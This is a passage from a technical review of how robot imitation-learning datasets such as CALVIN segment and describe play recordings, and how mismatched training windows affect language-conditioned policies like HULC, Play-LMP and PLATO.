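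Differences of this size can matter to a trained network. Moltisanti and colleagues shifted the ends of segments in videos of people handling objects, while keeping the overlap with the original above 0.5. The accuracy of two action-recognition systems then fell by between 2 and 10%. Re-annotating one dataset under explicit rules about where an action starts and ends raised accuracy by more than 4%. These systems name actions and do not control a robot, so the results give little evidence of how much a policy's performance would drop.

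The same measure of overlap can be used to compare random windows with human annotators. In the earlier model of equal subtasks without gaps, a window of exactly the right length but with a random start has an average overlap of 0.62 with the subtask it mostly covers. This is close to the 0.63 that Moltisanti and colleagues found between people working without written rules. Real random windows overlap less because they are also too short. With 3-second subtasks, the average is 0.42 for 1.5-second windows and 0.25 for 24-frame windows.

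But windows with the same overlap can do different amounts of harm. If two annotators disagree about whether the reach belongs to opening the drawer, both have still marked frames that help carry out that command. A random window that is off by the same amount may include the end of a button press, which doesn't help open the drawer.

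## How CALVIN assigns descriptions and cuts training windows

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2022) is a public benchmark that combines recordings of robot play for training with a fixed test of how well a policy follows written instructions. The recordings come from a simulator that stores the exact position of every object, so a program attached the descriptions without anyone having to watch the clips. Hoepner and colleagues added random segments to CALVIN's data in one of their experiments, so the way CALVIN cuts and labels recordings affects how to interpret their results.

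CALVIN has four simulated desks, named A to D. Each has a robot arm with a gripper, a drawer, a sliding door, a button that toggles a green light, a switch for a light bulb, and three coloured blocks. The desks differ in their textures and in the positions of the door, drawer, button and switch. Three untrained people steered the arm with virtual-reality equipment for about six hours at each desk, or 24 hours in total. They knew nothing about the tasks the policy would later face and were told only to explore without dropping objects from the table.

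### How the labelling program works

Mees and colleagues define 34 tasks, each as a change between two states of the simulator. The drawer counts as opened if it has moved out by at least 10 cm, and the sliding door as moved if it has travelled at least 12 cm. A block counts as rotated if it has turned more than 60 degrees about the vertical axis without tipping more than 30 degrees. To test a stretch of recording, the program sets the simulator to the first frame and then to the last, and compares the two states. Because the test uses only those two states, it works on a sequence of any length.

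The program produces descriptions as follows:

1. Draw a random sequence of 64 frames, about 2.1 seconds.
2. Check whether the robot completed one of the 34 tasks between the first frame and the last.
3. Reject the sequence if the robot completed that task, or any other, in the first half.
4. Otherwise, pick at random one of about 11 sentences that people wrote for the task, and attach it.

The third step keeps the hand's approach to the object in the training data. Before the robot can open a drawer, its hand has to reach the handle, and a policy never trained on this movement under the command "open the drawer" would not have learned how to begin from the other side of the desk.

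People wrote the sentences, but a program chose which frames to attach them to. Some later papers describe this differently, such as Hoepner and colleagues, who say that human annotators labelled the segments. The distinction matters because an annotator who watches a clip can adapt the sentence to it, whereas CALVIN's program selects a sentence based only on which task the robot completed. In the notes to their code, Mees, Hermann and colleagues even offer an option that replaces every sequence's sentence with another from the same task's set.

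CALVIN has 389 different sentences according to the paper's appendix, and "over 400" according to its main text. The paper also mentions 20,000 descriptions, so each sentence must occur about 50 times on average. In the 2020 dataset, annotators instead typed a separate sentence for each of the 10,000 clips.

Mees and colleagues say that they described 1% of the data. This agrees with the figure of 20,000 if the 1% is the number of described sequences divided by the number of recorded time steps, about 2.4 million. But 20,000 sequences of 64 frames, laid end to end, would fill just over half of the recording. Random sequences overlap, so the true coverage is lower, but probably well above 1%.

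### What the rule guarantees

Every description in CALVIN names a change that took place between the first and last frames. This rules out the two worst kinds of clip from the 2020 procedure, those in which nothing happens and those that stop before the action has had any result. But CALVIN has no descriptions of small movements such as "move your hand back slightly", because these are not among the 34 tasks.

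The rule does not place either end of the sequence at a boundary. The described sequences are therefore windows that passed a test, although the CALVIN literature usually calls them segments.

The earlier example shows how loosely a sentence can fit its sequence. The drawer opening takes up frames 49 to 96, between a button press and a block pickup. Suppose that the program registers each task on its last frame. A 64-frame sequence qualifies for a drawer sentence only if it starts between frames 48 and 64. An earlier start would put the button press in the first half, and a later one would put the drawer opening there, so 17 of every 48 possible starts qualify.

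The earliest of these sequences runs from frame 48 to frame 111 and contains the whole opening, plus 15 frames of the hand moving toward the block. The latest runs from frame 64 to frame 127, so it lacks the first 15 frames of the opening and ends with 31 frames of the block pickup. Every accepted sequence in this example is a straddling window, with roughly a quarter to a half of its frames belonging to the next subtask. The rule protects the first half of a sequence against a neighbouring task, but it has no similar check for the frames after completion.

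Tasks in real play are less closely packed than this, because operators also pause, wander and do things that no task definition covers. A sequence that ends in a pause is relatively harmless. But the check on the first half can also miss actions outside the 34 tasks. For example, if the operator pushes a block 8 cm, which is short of the 10 cm threshold, the program treats that stretch as if nothing had happened.

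A different problem arises when the operator completes two tasks in quick succession, such as pressing the button and flipping the light switch less than 32 frames later. The program rejects a sequence that starts after the press, because the flip falls in its first half, and it also rejects a sequence with the press in its first half. The flip can therefore receive a description only from a sequence with both events in its second half, and the paper does not say what the program does with such a sequence. It might discard the sequence or describe just one of the two tasks. Either way, the described data favour tasks that follow about a second with no other task, and fast play is probably underrepresented.

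### Where the sentence and the motion can still disagree

The program compares only two frames, so it cannot detect how the robot caused a change. A block counts as pushed to the right if it has moved more than 10 cm to the right and rests on a surface in both frames. This condition also holds if the operator picks up the block, carries it to the right and puts it down within the second half of a sequence. The policy would then learn from a carrying motion paired with the instruction to push.

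Choosing the sentence at random also causes errors. The "unstack blocks" task covers both lifting the top block off a tower and knocking the tower down. Its sentences include "collapse the stacked blocks" and an instruction to go to the tower and take off the top block, and the program can attach either one to either motion. Similarly, one drawer sentence is an instruction to grasp the handle and open the drawer, and the program can attach it to a sequence that begins with the hand already on the handle.

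Some task definitions restrict where a sequence can start or end. Lifting a block only counts if the gripper isn't touching the block in the first frame, so the grasp is always included. Placing a block in the drawer or cabinet only counts if the gripper is already holding the block in the first frame. Stacking only counts if the gripper has let go by the last frame. Tasks that operate the drawer, sliding door, button or switch have no such conditions.

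These are weaknesses in principle, but Mees and colleagues do not report how many descriptions misstate the motion, and carried blocks may be uncommon. In the changelog for the CALVIN code, they did report a "major bug" on 16 September 2022 that had put wrong descriptions on the data for desks A to C and for all four desks together. In the notes to a later system, Mees, Hermann and Burgard trace the bug to an error in switching between desks during automatic labelling. A person watching the clips would probably have noticed the problem sooner.

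### The second cut, at training time

The labelling program makes the first cut. The training procedure then makes another, because the networks take in sequences of limited length.

Mees and colleagues trained a baseline policy with multicontext imitation learning on windows of 16 to 32 frames. In *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Mees, Hermann and Burgard (2022) trained a later policy, HULC, on windows of 20 to 32 frames. In both cases, they padded shorter windows to 32 frames. The CALVIN paper reports about 40 million windows. Like the 2020 paper, it gives the length of each as 1 to 2 seconds, but even 32 frames last only 1.1 seconds.

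Hoepner and colleagues report that the described segments in CALVIN are 32 to 64 frames long, although the appendix of the CALVIN paper mentions only sequences of 64. A 32-frame training window can hold all of a 32-frame segment, but at most half of a 64-frame one.

Neither the CALVIN paper nor the HULC paper says where in a described segment the training windows fall. Under the labelling rule, the robot completes the task somewhere in the second half of a 64-frame segment. If windows can start anywhere with equal probability, and each frame of the second half is equally likely to be the moment of completion, the share of windows that include this moment is as follows.

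| Window length | Ends before completion | Includes completion | Starts after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 frames | 63% | 31% | 5% |
| 26 frames | 58% | 41% | 2% |
| 32 frames | 50% | 50% | 0% |

So even the longest windows would miss the completion half the time, and they would miss it more often when a task finishes late in its segment. A 32-frame window has 33 possible positions in a 64-frame segment, and only 8 of them include any of the last 8 frames. If the drawer passes the 10 cm mark at frame 57, windows in the other 25 positions end before it counts as open under CALVIN's definition. If it passes the mark on the last frame, windows in 32 of the 33 positions miss that moment.

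The annotators in 2020 saw only a short clip and had to guess the purpose of the motion. The sentence for these partial windows instead comes from a longer segment in which the robot completed the task, so "open the drawer" correctly states the purpose of the reach even in a window that ends before the drawer moves. The reach is a good example for a policy that learns to choose the next action from the current observation and the sentence, because it shows what to do under that command when the hand is still far from the handle.

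In the sequence from frame 64 to frame 127, the drawer is open from frame 96, so imitating the remaining 31 frames teaches the policy to move toward a block when given the command "open the drawer". Drawing shorter windows keeps these frames after completion in the training data and spreads them across more examples.

### HULC's alignment loss

A shorter window can do harm when training compares the whole window with the sentence, and HULC's training includes such a comparison. Mees and colleagues added it because CALVIN's block instructions often differ by one word. The baseline policy sometimes made the right movement but with the red block when the instruction named the blue one.

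The comparison is a contrastive loss, a training term that rewards the network for matching items that belong together and telling apart items that do not. One part of HULC reads all the images in a window and converts them into a list of numbers x. Another converts the sentence into a list y. For a batch of M windows with their sentences, the computer calculates a score for every combination of window i and sentence j:

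score(i, j) = cos(x_i, y_j) · exp(τ)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction, and τ is a number that the network learns. This gives an M × M table of scores, in which only the M diagonal scores belong to true pairs. The contrastive term, which has a weight of 3, raises the diagonal scores relative to the others in the same row and column. Training also includes ordinary imitation of the operator's actions and a term for a learned summary of the behaviour in the window.

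Mees and colleagues remark that the meaning of an instruction becomes apparent only after the robot has acted for several timesteps, so the network should use a representation of the whole sequence rather than a single image. CALVIN has five tasks that can start with a reach for the blue block on the table: lifting it, pushing it left or right, and rotating it left or right. A short window that contains only the reach may not show which task the robot is doing. The contrastive loss still trains the network to give a high score to the sentence that came with the segment, and lower scores to sentences for the other four tasks if they occur in the batch. The network can only do this by guessing or by memorising the clip.

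Applying the loss only to windows near the end of a segment would reduce the problem. The paper does not say whether HULC does this. The released code would show whether it does, and is worth checking before using HULC as evidence about partial windows.

The contrastive loss also has a source of error unrelated to windows. In the notes to the HULC code, Mees and colleagues state that each of eight graphics cards processes 32 described and 32 undescribed sequences at a time. The 32 described sequences will often include two of the same task. If all 34 tasks were equally common, a given sequence would have about a 60% chance of sharing its task with at least one of the other 31. The loss then treats "open the drawer" as a wrong description of a clip whose own description is "go open the drawer".

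### What the 2022 results measured

CALVIN's main test consists of 1,000 different chains of five instructions. The policy receives each new instruction only after completing the previous one, and the chain ends if it fails. The average sequence length is the mean number of instructions completed per chain, from 0 to 5. The instructions use wordings that do not occur in the training data. Before each new chain, the robot returns to a neutral position so that the policy can't infer the task from the arm's starting position.

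The table gives the scores that Mees and colleagues report for HULC and the earlier method. All policies were tested at desk D.

| Policy | Training desks | First instruction completed | All five completed | Average sequence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCIL, original baseline | D | 34.4% | 0.08% | 0.41 |
| MCIL, with relative actions | D | 76.4% | 9.3% | 1.82 |
| HULC, without the alignment loss | D | 80.1% | 21.8% | 2.29 |
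| HULC | D | 82.7% | 28.3% | 2.64 |
| HULC | A, B, C and D | 88.9% | 38.3% | 3.06 |
| HULC | A, B and C | 41.8% | 1.1% | 0.67 |

Removing the contrastive alignment loss lowered the average sequence length from 2.64 to 2.29. Each figure is a mean over three training runs, which varied by much less than this difference. A version trained to predict the sentence's numerical representation from the images scored 2.45, while one trained to classify single pairs as matching or not did no better than the version without an alignment loss. Mees and colleagues suspect that the contrastive loss works best because it compares each window with many wrong sentences at once.

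The chain format magnifies small differences. If a policy completed every instruction with the same probability p, its average sequence length would be

p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵

A p of 75% gives 2.29, and a p of just over 79% gives 2.64, so the gain from the alignment loss is equivalent to about four more successes per hundred instructions.

HULC and its variant without the loss both trained on windows of 20 to 32 frames, so this gain shows only that aligning video with sentences helped under those conditions. It does not show whether partial windows hurt performance, or by how much. The loss might have helped more with windows that always included the task's completion, but testing this would require keeping the loss and changing only where the windows fall.

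Other changes had larger effects. Two of them, neither of which altered the descriptions, raised the earlier method's score from 0.41 to 1.82. The method predicted small movements relative to the gripper instead of absolute positions, and random image shifts made the network less dependent on exact pixels. Removing the image shifts from HULC lowered its score by 0.65, nearly twice the drop from removing the alignment loss.

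The scores in the bottom two rows may come from faulty labels, because a journal accepted the HULC paper in July 2022, two months before the announcement of wrong descriptions for those sets of desks. The notes to the code do not give the number of wrong descriptions or how much the correction changed the results. The bug does not affect the single-desk results.

### Training on described segments alone

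Both HULC and the original baseline use the whole recording, with goal images wherever there is no description. GR-1, which Wu, Jing and colleagues presented in *Unleashing Large-Scale Video Generative Pre-training for Visual Robot Manipulation* in 2023, uses a simpler approach, training only on the described segments of CALVIN.

This option wastes less data than the 1% figure suggests, since the described segments may cover much of the recording's running time. It also removes the need to cut random windows from the rest. However, it does not tighten the segments. The policy still trains on whatever the operator did after completing the task, and if the program described a carried block as pushed, the policy still trains on that description. But every action it learns from now has a description checked by CALVIN's rule.

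GR-1 could discard so much play because it did not have to learn everything from CALVIN. It was first trained on a large amount of video from elsewhere. Several other systems on the list of open models that Mees and colleagues maintain also build on earlier training. *Vision-Language Foundation Models as Effective Robot Imitators* starts from a network that already connects images with words, and another entry starts from a pre-trained image editor. For such systems, CALVIN's descriptions are no longer one of the few sources for learning what words mean, as descriptions were for the 2020 policy.

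At least one newer system, *GR-MG*, still uses the undescribed data. According to its subtitle, it uses "partially annotated data" through several kinds of goal. *GR-MG* appears in a longer version of the list, in a copy of the repository that also includes the changelog from Mees and colleagues. The more recent entries include FLOWER and *Unified Vision-Language-Action Model*.

### What a CALVIN score can show about mismatch

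Later policies have surpassed HULC's score of 2.64, completing more than four of the five instructions on average. A policy can therefore follow CALVIN's instructions reliably after training on segments with loosely cut ends. Without a comparison to the same policy trained on more tightly cut segments, these scores don't show whether the loose ends reduce performance.

The test also misses some of the errors that the labelling rule allows, because the program that decides whether a policy has completed an instruction uses the same task definitions as the program that chose the training segments. If the policy has learned to carry a block when told to push it right, the block still ends up more than 10 cm to the right, and the attempt can count as a success even though a person watching might not call it one.

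Extra movement after completion also does little harm, because the next instruction replaces the old one as soon as the policy has opened the drawer. A policy that would go on to reach for a block, because so many of its drawer segments ended that way, is rarely left on the old instruction long enough to do so. In a house, where the user may say "open the drawer" and then nothing more for a minute, the habit would be easy to notice.

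CALVIN's score should be more sensitive to missing approaches than to extra frames at the end. Every chain begins from the neutral position, and every later instruction begins wherever the previous task left the hand, so the policy must nearly always travel to the object before manipulating it. A policy that had learned only the final pull on the drawer would fail often. The labelling rule happens to preserve the approach better than the end.

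Comparisons between published systems cannot isolate these effects, because the systems also differ in their networks, prior training, cameras and how much of the play data they use. The benchmark has changed too. According to its changelog, Mees and colleagues altered the success criteria for pushing and lifting in February 2022 and made small changes to the mix of tasks in the chains. Scores show the effect of mismatch only when the same policy is trained on differently cut segments and everything else stays fixed.

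## What a policy learns from mismatched windows

The training rule itself shows what effect mismatched windows should have. Imitation training raises the probability of each recorded action, given what the robot observed and the description of the window. Take one state s and one description l, and collect every frame that shows s inside a window described as l. If the operator took action a in n(a) of these N frames, the frames contribute

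Σ_a n(a) log π(a | s, l)

to the sum that training maximises. The probabilities must add up to one, so this is greatest when

π(a | s, l) = n(a) / N

The policy copies the share of each action among the frames that carry the description, whether or not those actions helped to carry it out. Grouping the frames by the subtask k that was really under way gives

π(a | s, l) = Σ_k p(k | s, l) · p(a | s, k)

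Here p(k | s, l) is the share of the frames that belong to subtask k, and p(a | s, k) is how often an operator doing k takes action a in that state. If every window matched its description, one subtask would have a share of 1 and the rest would drop out. With mismatched windows, the policy learns a mixture. (The formula assumes that an operator's choice depends only on the state and the subtask. A real network also blends similar states, so it follows the formula only roughly.)

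### An invented example

Suppose annotators labeled 300 windows "open the drawer". In 270 of them, the hand never comes near the button. Another 25 begin with the end of a button press, when the finger is just above the button, and the annotators left the press out of the label as a minor action. The last 5 begin with the finger in the same place, but the hand goes straight to the drawer.

Only 25 of the 300 windows (8%) contain a stray button press. But only 30 windows contain a frame with the finger just above the button, so those 30 alone determine what the policy does from that position. In 25 of them, the operator presses the button. From that position, a policy told to open the drawer therefore presses the button first 83% of the time, or every time if it always takes the most probable action. A policy that outputs one average movement would push mostly down and slightly sideways, which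 no operator did.

The description still has some effect. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022) sets out this kind of training in general form, as imitation conditioned on an outcome that the recording later reached. Applying Bayes' rule to it gives

π(a | s, l) = β(a | s) · p(l | s, a) / p(l | s)

where β(a | s) is how often the operator took action a in that state under any description. Say that 1,000 described windows begin with the finger above the button, and that the operator presses in 900 of them. "Open the drawer" belongs to 25 of the 900 and to 5 of the other 100. The sentence therefore lowers the probability of a press from 90% to 83%. The policy has learned that the words point away from the button, but not strongly enough to overcome what operators usually do there.

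### Why the harm gathers near boundaries

The earlier model, in which subtasks of equal length L follow one another without gaps, shows where such errors fall. Assume that windows are no longer than a subtask, and that annotators name whichever subtask fills more of the window. For a frame that lies d frames from a boundary, the share of windows containing it that carry the neighbouring subtask's description is

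1/2 − d/w for d up to w/2, and zero beyond that

where w is the window length. With 32-frame windows, the share is a half at the boundary, a quarter at 8 frames and zero from 16 frames on. Averaged over the whole recording it is w/(4L). That makes one frame in six for 48-frame subtasks, and about 7% for 24-frame windows and 3-second subtasks, the rough figures for the 2020 dataset.

Even a low average rate of wrong examples can matter, because a robot given several instructions in a row starts most of them at a boundary between tasks. When the user says "open the drawer" just after the robot has pressed the button, the finger is still near the button, where wrong examples are most common.

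Whether the policy presses again depends partly on whether it can tell a finished action from an unfinished one. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar confusion in a robot that folds T-shirts. A folded shirt can look much like a crumpled one, and a single instruction for the whole task covers both flattening and folding. Without a second prompt naming the current subtask, the robot started flattening again in 5 of 10 trials, and in 4 of these it grabbed a shirt it had already folded or put away. Although a badly cut window didn't cause this, the mechanism is the same, because similar observations under one instruction are paired with conflicting actions.

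### The failure to expect from each misfit

Each way in which a window can miss its subtask should leave a different trace in behaviour.

| Misfit | What training pairs with "open the drawer" | Expected failure |
|---|---|---|
| Missing end | The reach and the grasp, but no pull | The robot stops at the handle or opens the drawer only part of the way |
| Missing start | The pull, with the hand already on the handle | The robot cannot get to the drawer from elsewhere |
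| Another subtask at the end | The opening, then a movement towards the block | The robot runs on into another action |
| Another subtask at the start | The end of a button press, then the drawer | The robot starts with the wrong action |

Partial windows, in the first two rows, leave out useful examples but add no false ones. If some windows labeled "open the drawer" show the reach and others show the pull, a policy that looks only at the current state can combine the two. Partial windows do more harm if annotators label every early clip "reach for the handle" and every late one "open the drawer", because then no example of "open the drawer" shows the reach. Straddling windows, in the last two rows, add false examples, and collecting more data of the same kind does not remove them.

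These failures are easy to find in current robots, but their cause is hard to trace. *APT* (2026) sorts the failures of π0.5, a widely used robot policy, in 20 trials that chained several tasks. All 20 failed. In 12, the robot did the wrong subtask or switched at the wrong time, and in 8 it chose the right subtask but got the target wrong. The paper doesn't link these errors to how the training data was cut, and a policy can switch at the wrong time for many other reasons.

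*See Less, Specify More* (2026) treats boundaries as a source of error, describing a frame paired with a slightly early or late instruction as noise in the training signal. To reduce this noise, it uses coarse subtasks and takes the whole recording into account when relabelling, but its training cannot represent uncertainty about where a boundary lies.

*ESI* (2026) goes further and removes some of the sentences. Each training window holds 50 actions and gets one sentence, chosen at its first frame. For a segment of at least 50 steps labelled after recording, the window keeps the subtask's sentence only if 25 or more steps of the segment remain. Otherwise the policy receives only the goal of the whole episode. With this rule, at most half of the actions paired with a subtask's sentence can come after the subtask has ended. The rule for shorter segments is weaker and keeps the sentence for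 any window that starts in the segment's first half. A window that starts at step 9 of a 20-step segment keeps its sentence, though as many as 39 of its 50 actions may come after the subtask has ended.

### Guessing a plan from the first frame

Policies for play data often have an extra component that mismatched windows can disturb. This is the learned variable that Lynch and colleagues added in 2019 to represent one way of reaching a goal. They called it a plan, and their method Play-LMP, for latent motor plans. The plan is a list of numbers, and three networks learn together to produce and use it:

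1. A recognition network reads the whole window and outputs a range of plans that fit it.
2. A proposal network sees only the first state and the goal, and outputs a range of plans that might connect them.
3. The policy receives the current state, the goal and a plan drawn from the recognition network's range, and learns to reproduce the recorded actions.

Training minimises

action error + β · KL(recognised plans ‖ proposed plans)

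where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the second distribution predicts the first, and β is a weight. When the robot is running, there is no finished window to read, so the policy has to rely on the proposal network. Lynch and Sermanet kept this design and replaced the goal state with the shared goal vector, so the proposal network works from the first frame and the sentence. The original CALVIN baseline of Mees and colleagues also uses a plan.

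Straddling windows make the plan harder for the proposal network to predict. In the invented example, 30 windows start in the same place and have the same sentence, but 25 need a plan that presses first and 5 need one that goes straight to the drawer. For simplicity, suppose a plan is a single number, 0 for pressing first and 1 for going straight to the drawer, and the recognition network places each window within about 0.1 of the right value (one standard deviation). The proposal network outputs a bell curve, and the KL term is smallest when that curve has its centre at 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.39. About 36% of the plans drawn from it fall within 0.2 of 0, and 5% fall within 0.2 of 1. The other 59% are close to neither plan, and the policy has had little training on them.

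The percentages are only illustrative, because real plans consist of many numbers and training also pushes the recognition network towards plans that are easier to propose. But the problem persists for any value of β. According to *PLATO* (Belkhale and Sadigh, 2022), a high β can make the plans so alike that they no longer reflect differences between windows. A low β lets them carry details that the proposal network cannot predict.

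A compound description such as "press the button, then open the drawer" would help here because it indicates which plan the proposal network should choose. The rule of naming only the main action removes that information. The same omission should hurt HULC's alignment loss, which also compares whole windows with sentences.

Partial windows can help the proposal network. Play-LMP draws a new plan about once a second while it runs, so it often has to propose one when the hand is already on the handle. Windows that start in the middle of an action provide examples of that situation.

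### A goal that the robot reached but the operator did not intend

Goal images cannot be false in the way descriptions can. Suppose the button in the invented example switches on a light, as it does in CALVIN. A goal image taken after the press shows the drawer open and the light on, so pressing the button was a correct step towards that goal, whereas the description "open the drawer" leaves out the light.

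But the last frame may not be what the operator was aiming at. Belkhale and Sadigh build their case against windows of fixed length on this point. Their goals contain only the state of the objects, on the grounds that a user cannot be expected to specify where the arm should end up. They see four problems:

- A short window may cover only the reach towards a block. The block has not moved, so the goal is identical to the starting state and gives no reason for the movement.
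- A long window may run from a push into a lift. Its last state then belongs to the lift and does not explain the push.
- Longer windows capture more of a task, but they also make the plan harder to guess from the first state and the goal.
- Random sampling gives an easy reach through empty space the same weight as a precise grasp.

The first problem is less serious for the goal images in the 2019 and 2020 work because they show the arm, and an image of a hand at the handle explains a reach. However, the user then has to supply an image with the arm in a suitable place, which Belkhale and Sadigh want to avoid.

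### PLATO's cuts at contact

PLATO cuts play wherever the robot starts or stops touching something. A program smooths the contact signal and marks each unbroken stretch of contact as an interaction. The stretch before an interaction is its approach, and the stretch after it is both its aftermath and the approach to the next interaction. The goal is the state of the objects at some point after contact has ended. If the robot slides a block along a table and lets go, any state from then on is a valid goal.

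The recognition network takes only the interaction as input. The proposal network receives the state of the objects at the start of the interaction and at the goal, but nothing about the robot. The policy learns both the approach and the interaction with the same plan and goal, so it learns the trip from the button to the drawer as part of opening the drawer.

PLATO still uses fixed-length windows of 2 to 4 seconds, but takes them from within each phase, with some overlap at the point of contact. More importantly, the goal no longer depends on where the window ends.

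Belkhale and Sadigh compared PLATO with Play-LMP in simulation. Programs that chose at random among scripted actions generated most of the play, about 15 hours in all. A person also recorded about 8 hours in the two-dimensional environment, after seeing the test tasks and being told to cover them equally. The table averages the success rates they report for individual tasks.

| Environment | Tasks | Play-LMP | PLATO |
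|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks in two dimensions, scripted play | 7 | 55% | 83% |
| Blocks in two dimensions, human play | 7 | 45% | 71% |
| Blocks on a flat table | 6 | 48% | 81% |
| Blocks and raised platforms | 8 | 69% | 92% |
| Mug and raised platforms | 10 | 72% | 88% |
| Drawer, cabinet and block | 10 | 34% | 73% |

PLATO outperforms Play-LMP slightly on short, simple actions and by much more on long ones. With blocks and platforms, Play-LMP succeeded in 88% of pushes and PLATO in 98%, but for lifting a block onto a platform, Play-LMP succeeded 51% of the time and PLATO 86%. Play-LMP never closed the cabinet. (PLATO closed it every time according to the text, though the detailed results seem to give 79%.) On a real robot, after training only in simulation, PLATO completed 35 of 40 pushes and Play-LMP 29. Belkhale and Sadigh tuned the window length for both methods, and the best length was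 the same for both in nearly every environment, so a poor choice of length for Play-LMP does not explain the difference.

Belkhale and Sadigh tested a variant, PLATO-R, that keeps the contact cuts and the goals after contact but whose proposal network also receives the robot's starting state, as in Play-LMP. It averaged 58% on the seven two-dimensional tasks, 3 points above Play-LMP and 25 below PLATO. Better cuts alone therefore achieved little in this test. They may still be necessary for the rest of the gain, but Belkhale and Sadigh did not test random windows with a proposal network that receives only object information.

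They also tested how much accurate contact signals matter by adding false ones. When 4%, 8% and 12% of the interactions were false, the average over the same seven tasks fell from 83% to 79%, 74% and 69%. This steady fall suggests that the method is sensitive to false contacts, although each figure comes from a single training run and most of the loss is in the two pulling tasks. They, however, consider the method robust and see no clear pattern in any single task.

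Splitting play by contact also misses some boundaries. A person might give "pick up the block" and "put it in the drawer" as two commands, but the gripper holds the block throughout, so PLATO would treat both as one interaction. PLATO also uses no sentences, so its results are evidence about whether arbitrary windows give a policy poor goals, but not about the additional harm from a wrong description.

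### When the length of the window matters by itself

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Relay Policy Learning*, found that longer windows made a policy worse. They used 400 recordings of a person operating a simulated kitchen, each involving four objects such as the microwave and the kettle. The upper level of their system picks an intermediate state every 30 steps, and the lower level tries to reach it. As they lengthened the lower level's training windows, performance declined, both after imitation and after further training by trial and error. They attribute the decline to the longer behaviour the lower level then has to learn.

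This system also uses states as goals, so false descriptions cannot explain the decline. A longer window is harder to learn from even when its goal is correct. Anyone who lengthens windows has to weigh the benefit of capturing whole subtasks against this added difficulty.

Gupta and colleagues also tried a hand-written rule that started a new segment each time an object had moved by a set amount. These segments fit the task better than fixed windows, as PLATO's do, but the policy did worse with them after trial-and-error training. They were longer and varied in length, which made successful behaviour harder to discover. The result shows that cutting at true boundaries can make learning harder. It does not contradict PLATO's result, because the upper level of the kitchen system supplies intermediate goals and PLATO has no such level.

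Choosing better places to cut demonstrations improved two policies outside robotics. In *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained GROOT and STEVE-1, which play the video game Minecraft, on new segments. GROOT had originally trained on fixed windows of 128 frames, and STEVE-1 on windows of random length between 15 and 200 frames. The new segments ended where a network suddenly became worse at predicting the player's next action, or where the game had logged an event such as crafting an item. Average performance across 12 tasks rose by 63.7% for GROOT and 52.1% for STEVE-1.

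These are averages of relative gains, and a few tasks with low starting scores raise them considerably. STEVE-1's average success rate still improved clearly, from 41% to 54%. Deng and colleagues kept the original limits on length and most of the other settings, so their comparison isolates the effect of the cuts better than PLATO's does. STEVE-1 follows text, but it first learns from goals computed from video, so the gain does not come from correcting human descriptions. It supports the view that windows with arbitrary ends give a policy poor goals even when no one has mislabeled them.

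### The case that the harm is limited

The best evidence that robots can tolerate random windows comes from Lynch and Sermanet. The table shows their results for policies that worked from camera images. The single tasks cover 18 kinds of action, and each chain is four instructions in a row.

| Training data | Goal given in the test | Single tasks | Chains of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations with sentences | Sentence | 20.0% | 7.1% |
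| Play cut down to 1.5 hours, with sentences | Sentence | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| All play, goal images only | Image | 66.4% | 53.0% |
| All play, with sentences | Sentence | 68.6% | 52.1% |

Chains of tasks are a sharper test than single tasks of whether descriptions of straddling windows do most of their harm at boundaries. If they do, the policy that follows sentences should fall behind the one that follows goal images in the chains, because each new instruction begins at the end of the last task. The sentence policy goes from 2 points ahead on single tasks to 1 point behind in the chains, but this shift is well within the margins of error.

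In a separate experiment, the policy received the exact positions of the objects instead of images and completed 88.5% of single tasks after training on the same kind of random windows. Mismatch therefore caused at most 11.5% of those tasks to fail, so most of the failures in the table probably come from vision. This limit applies only to these tests, which check whether the robot achieved the result and may not register a stray movement before or after it.

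Two features of the method probably protect the policy from false descriptions. The policy learned most of its control from goal images, which contain no such descriptions. Its sentence encoder also takes only the sentence as input, so "open the drawer" becomes the same 32 numbers wherever the hand is. The encoder therefore cannot represent an exception such as "press first if the finger is above the button". The policy network would have to learn that exception from the described windows, while many goal images of open drawers train it against the exception.

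So the near tie between sentences and images is weak evidence about policies that train without goal images. *Dita* (2025), a later policy tested on CALVIN, leaves out the undescribed play, as GR-1 did before it. Every CALVIN example these policies train on has a description, and they have no goal images to offset a wrong one. The tie also does not show that windows with arbitrary ends are harmless, because both policies in that comparison trained on them and, if PLATO's argument about goals is right, both performed worse as a result.

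The second comparison in Lynch and Sermanet's favour, 47.1% against 20.0%, sets random windows of play against cleanly cut demonstrations of equal total length. The demonstrations had the better cuts and still lost by a wide margin, so the way the windows were cut cannot have been the most important factor. But the two policies differed in more than their cuts:

- The policy trained on demonstrations had no goal images, so it learned all its control from 1,800 described recordings.
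- Because play covers more states, the policy more often has a relevant example when something goes wrong. Lynch and Sermanet saw the play-trained policies recover from early mistakes, while small errors built up in the others.
- The play policy may have had more sentences. Lynch and Sermanet cut the play down to 1.5 hours, but they do not say whether they also reduced the set of 10,000 described windows.

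Earlier results show that play has an advantage even without language. Lynch and colleagues compared one Play-LMP policy with 18 separate policies, each trained on demonstrations of a single task. All of them received exact object positions. Play-LMP succeeded in 85.5% of trials and the single-task policies in 70.3%. Play-LMP still reached 71.8% with only 30 minutes of play, while the single-task policies had 90 minutes of demonstrations in total. The variety of play can evidently make up for much careless cutting, but these results don't show how much better the same play would work with careful cuts. Hoepner and colleagues studied that question in 2025.

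## Random segments against true ones, and a model that learns where to cut

Hoepner and colleagues varied the source of the described examples while keeping the policy type and the number of examples fixed. They started with a dataset of described segments, kept the descriptions for a small part of it, and tried to make up for the rest with segments that a program had described. A source of segments is good if it restores most of the performance lost by discarding the original descriptions.

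The experiments used two environments, BabyAI and CALVIN. In BabyAI, the grid world mentioned earlier, an agent has to walk to a named object in a room that holds seven others. A program that can solve every task generated the play. It got a new target whenever it reached the current one, so tasks follow one another without pauses, and the active instruction is known at every step. In CALVIN, people recorded the play.

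The procedure was the same in both:

1. Keep 10% of the described segments in BabyAI, or 25% in CALVIN, as a starting set.
2. Train a classifier on the starting set to watch a clip and name the instruction. On segments kept back for checking, it was right about 92% of the time in BabyAI and 95% in CALVIN.
3. Collect more segments, let the classifier describe them, and add them until the dataset is as large as the original.
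4. Train a new policy on the enlarged dataset and test it.

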